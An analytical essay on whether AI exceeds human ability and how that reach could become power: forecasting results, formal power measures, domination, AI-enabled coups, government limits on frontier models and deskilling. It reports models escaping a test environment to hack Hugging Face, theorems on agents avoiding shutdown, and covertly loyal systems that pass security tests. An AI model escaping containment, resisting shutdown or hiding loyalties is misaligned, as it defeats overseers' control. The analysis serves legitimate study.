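In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore consider the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI incoherent.

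They allow an exception for speed. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. They think few real tasks are like this. Where machines must react quickly, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

Comparing an AI with people who can use it is a weak test of whether it reaches things they cannot. A chess grandmaster who copies a program's moves plays as well as the program, but only because the program chose the moves. By the coalition argument, people can match an AI in this way at any task it will do for them, so a real test has to compare it with people who have every tool except that AI.

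Kapoor and Narayanan make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters and limited patience in persuaders.

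Many persuasion experiments do not test this prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite one in which participants only reported whether they believed a claim, or gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Ethical experimenters can't try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, so direct evidence is hard to get.

### Forecasting results in 2026

Forecasting is easier to test. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a tie.

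| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08, so only the best AI forecasters have caught up with the professionals.

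Other comparisons have found similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) says AI can compete with the best human forecasters, which he had doubted a year earlier. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

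*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says events have refuted both predictions or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, because the bots have matched the professionals but the prediction fails only if they clearly outperform them. In December 2025, Ren and Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would outperform most trained forecasters by the end of November 2026. In Wilson's results, the bots had not overtaken the professionals by then.

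The scores so far fit two explanations equally well. Bots may have reached the same ceiling as people, or they may still be improving and only passing through the human level. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this question a great test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view and expects a decisive answer within two years.

Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, examines the case for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Daniel Reeves and colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets on sports and film takings beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%. But sports leagues work hard to keep matches even, which makes results harder to predict. Alexander compares forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better,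 and guessing 50% every time scores 0.25. Markets beat that score by 0.04 in sports, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Geopolitics is therefore much more predictable than sport, though this does not show how much more AI could predict.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%, but he expects only modest gains even then. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on which earlier advance he takes as a guide. He bases the highest figure on programs' lead over people in chess, so these figures are more illustrations than estimates.

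### What Kapoor and Narayanan have said since

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029 because of rare errors. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves recursively. He hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together.

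Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call advanced AI transformative and argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. None of their four theses requires AI's capabilities to stop near the human level. Their position could therefore hold even if the forecasting prediction failed, but that failure would weaken the claim that AI will not greatly exceed trained people.

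### Strange intelligence

A single scale of ability works for one task, but the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it does not work for intelligence as a whole. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Both sides of the forecasting debate treat ability as a single scale, on which AI is below, level with or above people.

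Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling everyday objects, while a person scores 50 and 60. The AI has the higher average, 60 to 55, if both skills count equally, but the person leads by about 57 to 50 if handling objects counts double.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and unfamiliar ones "strange intelligence". They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman insight and surprising errors sometimes appearing in the same field. In the terms used earlier, each side then has some exclusive reach:

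R(AI, t) ∖ R(people, t) ≠ ∅ and R(people, t) ∖ R(AI, t) ≠ ∅

Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier mislabels it. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence. So an AI's general ability cannot be judged from one absurd mistake or from a high score on an IQ test.

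AI could therefore reach important things that people cannot while still failing at things a child can do. Anyone who waited for it to match people at everything would notice this too late. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. That seems less certain, because different designs can succeed at the same task, and very few things may remain that only people can do.

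Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how fast AI can catch up with people on a task. The benchmark places a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's verification, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

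The designers chose tasks that people found easy and AI found hard, so the low scores in March exaggerated how far behind AI was overall. Publishing the test also gave developers a target. The result shows that AI can close a gap in eight months once developers can measure it, but it is weaker evidence about human abilities that nobody has turned into a test.

### Small advantages that look like magic

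Even if AI never far surpasses the best people, it could have large advantages over everyone else. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* accepts that no mind can override physics, but notes that some people already do things that others find almost unbelievable. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender.

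Readers of the essay objected to its examples. Rainbolt's video showed only his best guesses, and he credits his skill to practice. Surrender was probably in the robbers' own interest, so Voss's success does not contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion. These cases show what specialised training can do, but they are little evidence about general intelligence. Another reader replied that an AI could have many such skills at once and run many copies of itself, which no person can do.

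Repetition can also turn a small advantage into a large one. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets loses almost half of them, but over 1,000 bets of £1 each gains £100 on average and has less than a one in a thousand chance of finishing with a loss. One founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks such results are possible without superhuman judgement, because an AI can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

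## How wider reach becomes power, and whose power it is

Political theorists distinguish "power to", the ability to bring something about, from "power over", the ability to change what other people do, get or can choose, whether or not they agree. A surgeon has the power to remove an appendix but no power over a patient who can refuse the operation. A prison guard needs no unusual skill to have power over prisoners. An AI that wins money on a prediction market takes it from the people who bet the other way, but it can't make them bet. Reach is a form of "power to", so anyone who fears an AI's wider reach has to explain how it would turn into power over people.

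### Power as the best an agent can get

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, imagine drawing an agent's goal at random, so that every outcome gets a random value, and then finding the most valuable outcome the agent could secure from its present position s. The agent's power is the average of these best values over many draws:

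Power(s) = average over goals of the best value attainable from s

Their full definition also gives less weight to later rewards and leaves out any reward for the starting position, which the agent can't control.

Suppose an agent can choose one of n outcomes, whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best value is below some number v only if all n values are, which has probability vⁿ. The expected best is therefore

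∫₀¹ (1 − vⁿ) dv = n / (n + 1)

An agent with one available outcome gets 0.5 on average, an agent with three gets 0.75 and an agent with nine gets 0.9. If people can bring about three outcomes, and an AI can bring about the same three and six more, the six that only the AI can reach add 0.15 to its average. Another 90 outcomes would add only 0.09.

The returns diminish because no outcome in this example can be far better than the rest. If one of the AI's extra outcomes were a cure for a fatal disease, worth 10 on the same scale, it would matter more than any number of ordinary ones. The number of options an agent has is therefore a poor guide to its power unless the options are similarly important.

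Knowledge also matters, as it did for the person at the locked safe. Turner and colleagues point to a lottery, where anyone could pick the right ticket but nobody knows which one it is. They therefore adapt the measure to count only what an agent knows how to do. Their example has five possible end states, two of which can each be reached only by one action among an astronomical number of others. With values between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average. One that knows how to reach the three easy end states gets 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five gets about 0.83. All three agents have the same actions available and differ in power only because they differ in knowledge.

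### Power as influence

The other measure, empowerment, leaves goals out. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as "how much control or influence" an agent has, in words that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions A can transmit to what its sensors register later, S′:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here I(A; S′) is the average number of bits someone would learn about the agent's actions from seeing only the later sensor readings. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero bits.

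If a heating dial has nine settings and each produces a different temperature, the householder has log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of control over the temperature. If the settings produce only three temperatures that the householder can tell apart, the figure falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and if someone disconnects the dial, it falls to zero.

Turner and colleagues object that the result depends on how far ahead one looks, and that two positions can have the same empowerment even though one gives more control over what happens along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) fixes part of this by measuring influence over the whole sequence of states, not just the last one. But empowerment still doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter, so someone who can choose among nine radio stations has the same empowerment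 as someone who can choose among nine wars.

### What happens when two agents want different things

Neither measure, as described so far, shows whether one party gains at another's expense. An AI's score could rise from 0.75 to 0.9 while everyone else's stayed the same or rose too, just as a new scientific instrument can let its owner see more without reducing what others can see.

The result changes if two parties share an outcome but only one of them chooses it. Suppose that people, left alone, could choose among three outcomes and would get 0.75 on average. An AI then chooses for everyone from nine. If it has the same goals as people, they get 0.9 and are better off. If its goals are unrelated to theirs, the outcome it chooses is no better for them than one picked at random, so they get 0.5 and are worse off even though the AI isn't trying to harm them. If its goals are exactly opposed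 to theirs, it chooses their worst outcome, and they get 0.1.

Empowerment can partly account for rivalry. *Goal Revelation* treats a robot's behaviour as part of a person's surroundings when calculating that person's empowerment. A robot that stops the householder from turning the dial reduces the householder's empowerment from 3.2 bits to zero, though the dial still works. The difference between what a person can do when the robot cooperates and when it obstructs roughly measures the robot's power over that person. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which programs designed to minimise a player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while those designed to maximise it were helpful. They add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power for itself tends to take power from others.

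### From exclusive reach to power over people

The argument that an AI's exclusive reach would give it power over people needs four premises:

1. Some of the results that only the AI can achieve matter to other people.
2. Those people cannot block them.
3. The AI, or whoever runs it, has the means to act.
4. It has a reason to act.

If the first three are true, the AI or its operator can decide something that others care about and cannot prevent. If the fourth is also true, this is likely to happen.

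**Whether the results matter.** Many results that only AI can reach don't matter for power. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which doctors could not do, but this gave nobody power over patients. Hacking is different, because anyone who finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can affect everyone who relies on it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the model's hacking ability alarmed the US government. An AI with one such ability would satisfy the premise, even if it had thousands of others that people lack but that are useless.

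**Whether people can block them.** Exclusive reach means that people can't bring about a result themselves, but they may still be able to prevent it. They can also block a plan without understanding it. A bank that requires two signatures for every large payment will stop some frauds that its managers have never imagined, and someone can switch off a computer without knowing what its program was about to do. Such defences fail when an action is over before anyone notices, like the price jumps that last less than a second and a half, or when it looks harmless until it can't be undone.

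An agent can also gain power by refusing to act. If only one company's AI could design treatments for a new epidemic, blocking the AI would mean going without treatment. The company could then set conditions, which would become harder to refuse as people relied more on its AI for other things.

An agent needs means as well as capability to have power. Many physicists understand how a nuclear weapon works, but they have no uranium and the police would stop them if they tried to get some. An AI similarly needs computers, money, equipment or people who will carry out its instructions. Governments can use the law to withhold all of these, mainly by restraining the people and companies that run the AI. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter that made it withdraw its two most capable models, although no government department had built anything like them.

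The objection is weaker if an AI can obtain the means for itself. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The models gained access that nobody had given them, but they did not gain lasting control of money or machines, and OpenAI did find out. Anthropic's withdrawal shows that law works on a company that obeys it. Neither case tests whether law could restrain a capable AI that was trying to evade it.

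Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent cares only about which of ten states it ends up in, and one of them is being switched off. If the value it places on each state is independent and random, being switched off is the best outcome for only one goal in ten. An agent with any of the other goals has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on survival itself.

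However, developers don't choose goals at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. The theorems also assume an agent that acts perfectly and sees everything relevant, and the researchers caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Even in theory, more power isn't always worth having. In one of their small examples, a step that raises an agent's power from 0.67 to 0.75 is the right choice for only a third of goals. Their result gives a reason to take power-seeking seriously in an AI whose goals nobody has managed to control, but it doesn't show how often such an AI would seek power. An AI that does what its operator wants could seek power without any reason of its own, because people have always had reasons to seek it.

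### Whether rival AIs would balance one another

People may be able to block one AI with another. A company with a similar model can find the same software flaws as the first AI and repair them, and a government can use its own AI to examine a rival's plans. The argument that wider reach becomes power is strongest if one AI is far ahead of all the others.

Some evidence suggests that leads in AI are short. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, several Chinese models are at or near the frontier despite three years of US restrictions on chip exports. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models that anyone can download rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Usage depends on price as well as ability, so this figure is better evidence of how widely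 people can get capable AI than of how close that AI is to the best.

A short lead might still be enough if its holder could do something irreversible in that time. Balance also requires that defenders can use their AI about as effectively as attackers. If an attacker needs to find only one flaw and a defender has to find them all, the attacker has an advantage even when their AIs are equally capable.

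Even a stable balance would mainly protect those who have an AI of comparable strength. When several great powers check one another, a small country between them may still have no say in the outcome. As in the game of Matching Pennies, people can lose control over an outcome without anyone else gaining that control.

### Pettit's kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that people would be less free if an AI could overrule them, even if it had no wish to. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces this idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* was the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave with a kind master might do as he liked all his life, but only because the master let him.

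In a definition from 1997, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes, one person dominates another to the extent that

- they have the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person who interferes to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A government that taxes its citizens doesn't necessarily dominate them if they can argue against the tax, challenge it in court and vote the government out. The definition requires only a capacity to interfere, so it doesn't depend on the fourth premise of the argument above.

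Sparrow, a philosopher, applies this to the hope that developers can make a superintelligence friendly. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He goes through several ways in which a friendly AI might avoid dominating people:

- **It interferes only for people's good.** So does a benevolent dictator. Sparrow holds that such power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it.
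- **It asks people what they want and carries it out.** Listening isn't enough, because people must also be able to stop the AI if its reasons don't convince them. Those who worry about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any such attempt.
- **It will never want to harm people.** They would still depend on its wishes, since it could harm them if it wanted to. Sparrow thinks that only an AI that *could not* act against their interests would leave them free.

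Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. The limits would also be dangerous if the fixed idea of people's interests turned out to be wrong. He concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

This conclusion depends on how much weight freedom in Pettit's sense should have. On the rival view, negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want, so a reliably friendly AI would leave them free. Someone could also accept Pettit's definition and still think that an end to most diseases was worth some domination. Critics have also objected that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet even without AI, because enough of anyone's neighbours could always join forces against them. That seems a smaller worry than a single superintelligence that could act on its own decision, because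 thousands of neighbours would first have to agree on a plan.

### Whether an AI can be a master

To be dominated is to depend on another's will, so it is unclear whether an AI that is not a person can dominate anyone. A river that could destroy a town at any moment endangers the people who live there, but it doesn't dominate them, because it makes no choices.

An AI falls somewhere between the river and the master. It need not be conscious to pursue goals, take account of what people say and choose between helping and obstructing them. If that is enough to have a will, Pettit's conditions can apply to it. Sparrow notes, however, that an AI may not be an agent at all if its designers have made it impossible for it to want certain things. Even then, the people in its care wouldn't automatically be free, because they would depend on whoever wrote the limits and could rewrite them.

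The theory applies more easily to the people who control AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies it to existing algorithms, which it describes as giving technology executives and foreign parties power over elections and over what individuals think, with little that those affected can do in return. The influence may not be that strong, but executives undoubtedly have wills, so for most purposes it isn't necessary to settle what an AI is before asking whether someone uses it to dominate others. The test is whether the people affected can contest what the AI does to them and get it changed.

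### Seizing power with AI

A dictator has always needed other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the state running. In August 1991 the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

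- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve that person covertly. The systems pass their security tests, the army or government adopts them, and they later act for their hidden master.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the use of superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking to themselves, and build up their power until they can take over.

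Only the last of these depends on exclusive reach. An army of obedient robots could help a plotter without doing anything that human soldiers can't, because it would follow orders that soldiers might refuse. A state could therefore be vulnerable to an AI-enabled coup even if AI never found a fact or strategy that people couldn't find themselves.

Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the argument rests on how past coups succeeded or failed and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. It also assumes that the AI would obey. One commenter noted that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person giving the instructions, that would be evidence that alignment (making AI do what people intend) was working. But the commenter also thought that human plotters would make it easier for an AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the means to seize control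 and couldn't easily use other people to watch it. The danger from people and the danger from AI may therefore add to each other.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The advice to share conflicts with the advice to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Giving a powerful hacking model to everyone would prevent a monopoly but would also equip criminals. A compromise is to give it to bodies that check one another, such as courts, legislatures and rival agencies, though each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal it from.

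### Models that most people cannot use

Companies already limit who can use their strongest models. Anthropic at first showed Mythos only to a handful of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of the same model. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased internal prototype.

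If an AI model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals, it makes sense for the company that built it to let their engineers use it first. But early access also lets those institutions do things their competitors can't, and the AI company's own staff may have the model even earlier. The public can't measure this advantage because outsiders can test only the models they are allowed to use. Published comparisons between people and AI may therefore understate what people inside a leading AI company can do with AI.

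### The US government and access to models

Until the summer of 2026 these companies chose their early users themselves. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for assessing frontier models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that developers would give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order.

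On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The models had been out for three days (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

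Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the legal basis is plausible but uncertain. Export law covers technical information, so it could cover a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and perhaps dangerous answers it gives. But it is far from clear that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export when the weights never leave the company's servers.

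The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, hostile users could still get most of the same help elsewhere after the model was withdrawn.

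*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such controls are hard to sustain while rivals offer comparable models. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got concessions. In its letter, it reserved the right to reimpose the controls and, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, set no criteria for doing so.

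The episode affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for general release. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported in mid-July that officials had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals.

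Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies have seen what happens when one refuses a request. The Center is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but its account of events agrees with Rozenshtein's. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have the power to block such models, with protection against favouritism.

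### Who can contest the decision

In June 2026 Anthropic had the widest reach but not the most power. It had built models that the government could not build, and the government switched them off. The government's power came from the law and from Anthropic's willingness to obey it. Anthropic's customers had neither the models nor the power, and by Friday night they could no longer do what they could do with Anthropic's help that morning.

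On Pettit's account, whether anyone could contest the government's use of this power matters more than the fact that the government had it. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026) called it secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner imagines an administration that secretly lets its own party use the newest model before an election and denies it to the opposition.

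The arrangement it replaced was no easier to contest, because people outside Anthropic and OpenAI had no vote or right of appeal when the companies chose their own partners. A government at least has to face elections, though voters can't judge decisions they never hear about. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that under both arrangements people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in who gets access.

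Conner wants Congress to require the government to disclose any restriction on a model, to let courts review the restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn it. Those rules would give a company like Anthropic a way to challenge restrictions. They would help its customers less unless the customers could also go to court. Spencer Fane notes that in June the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying or consulting the businesses that depended on the models.

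## How people come to depend on systems they cannot replace

When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers could wait or switch to a rival's model. They had relied on the withdrawn models, meaning they used them and planned on having them. Dependence is reliance that would be very hard or impossible to give up. A commuter who takes a taxi every morning relies on taxis but doesn't depend on them if a bus follows the same route. A patient whose kidneys have failed depends on a dialysis machine.

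The difference lies in the cost of leaving:

cost of leaving = results with the system − results with the best alternative + cost of changing over

Suppose an accounting firm can complete 100 sets of accounts a month by hand and 150 with AI. Leaving aside the cost of changing over, giving up the AI would reduce its output by 50 sets a month. If the firm then trains few new accountants, its staff might complete only 40 by hand ten years later. Giving up the AI would then reduce output by 110 sets a month, even though the AI is no better than before.

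The best alternative to one AI model is often another, so people can depend on AI in general without depending on any one company. Losing a skill is not always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The paper counts such a loss as disempowering only if people needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

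### How the cost of leaving rises

People usually start to depend on a system because it works better. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, who now turn to AI before documentation or senior colleagues. Most said they learned less deeply this way than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, only about matters such as business rules and overall design. One said that without AI "you wouldn't be doing so well".

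People may stop learning a skill even before AI can replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. A medical student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to become a radiologist. If enough students reason this way, hospitals will run short of radiologists and need the AI sooner.

Institutions then reorganise around the system. A hospital that uses AI to read scans in minutes will book more patients, employ fewer people to read them and promise faster results, and it can't keep those promises if the AI stops working. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some activities to become impossible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

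Competition makes it hard to avoid depending on AI. Two firms might both prefer to keep training their staff, but if one relies on AI instead and cuts its prices, the other has to follow or lose customers. Each decision can be reasonable for the firm that makes it, even if everyone would have preferred a different result.

### Doctors working without AI again

Researchers have mostly tested whether people lose skills when they practise less. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors did without the software once they were used to it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the results.

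The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

A fall that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0089), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they measured. But they did not assign procedures at random, so the patients or the season may have differed in ways they could not measure. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were only less attentive when they knew the software was off.

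A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
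|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. Adjusting for such differences removed almost all of this remaining gain. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, though the trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

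The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while their centres used it on others. The Norwegian doctors gave it up completely, and most then did dozens of colonoscopies without it. If they had lost some skill but regained it within a few weeks, the loss would barely affect their average for the whole phase. In that case, doctors who gave up AI would perform worse, but only temporarily. Three of the inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 procedures in the last phase, so the trial also provides little evidence about them individually.

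In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than doctors who had not. But they studied only six doctors and used existing records, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Pupils and programmers

AI might erode skills that experienced doctors already have, but it might also keep learners from acquiring skills in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group used neither. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in three grades.

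According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, pupils did 48% better while practising with the ordinary chatbot and 127% better with the protective one. Once the researchers took AI away, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI. The protective version largely removed this harm, but its users' advantage disappeared when they worked without it, so good work with AI was a poor guide to what pupils could do alone. The experiment covered part of one school course and can't show whether the pupils later caught up.

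In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with programmers for Anthropic. They asked 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

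The largest difference was in finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI programmers. The typical person without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical person with AI, so the AI group had less practice fixing them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more regardless of approach. The session also lasted only about an hour, while people build professional skills over years.

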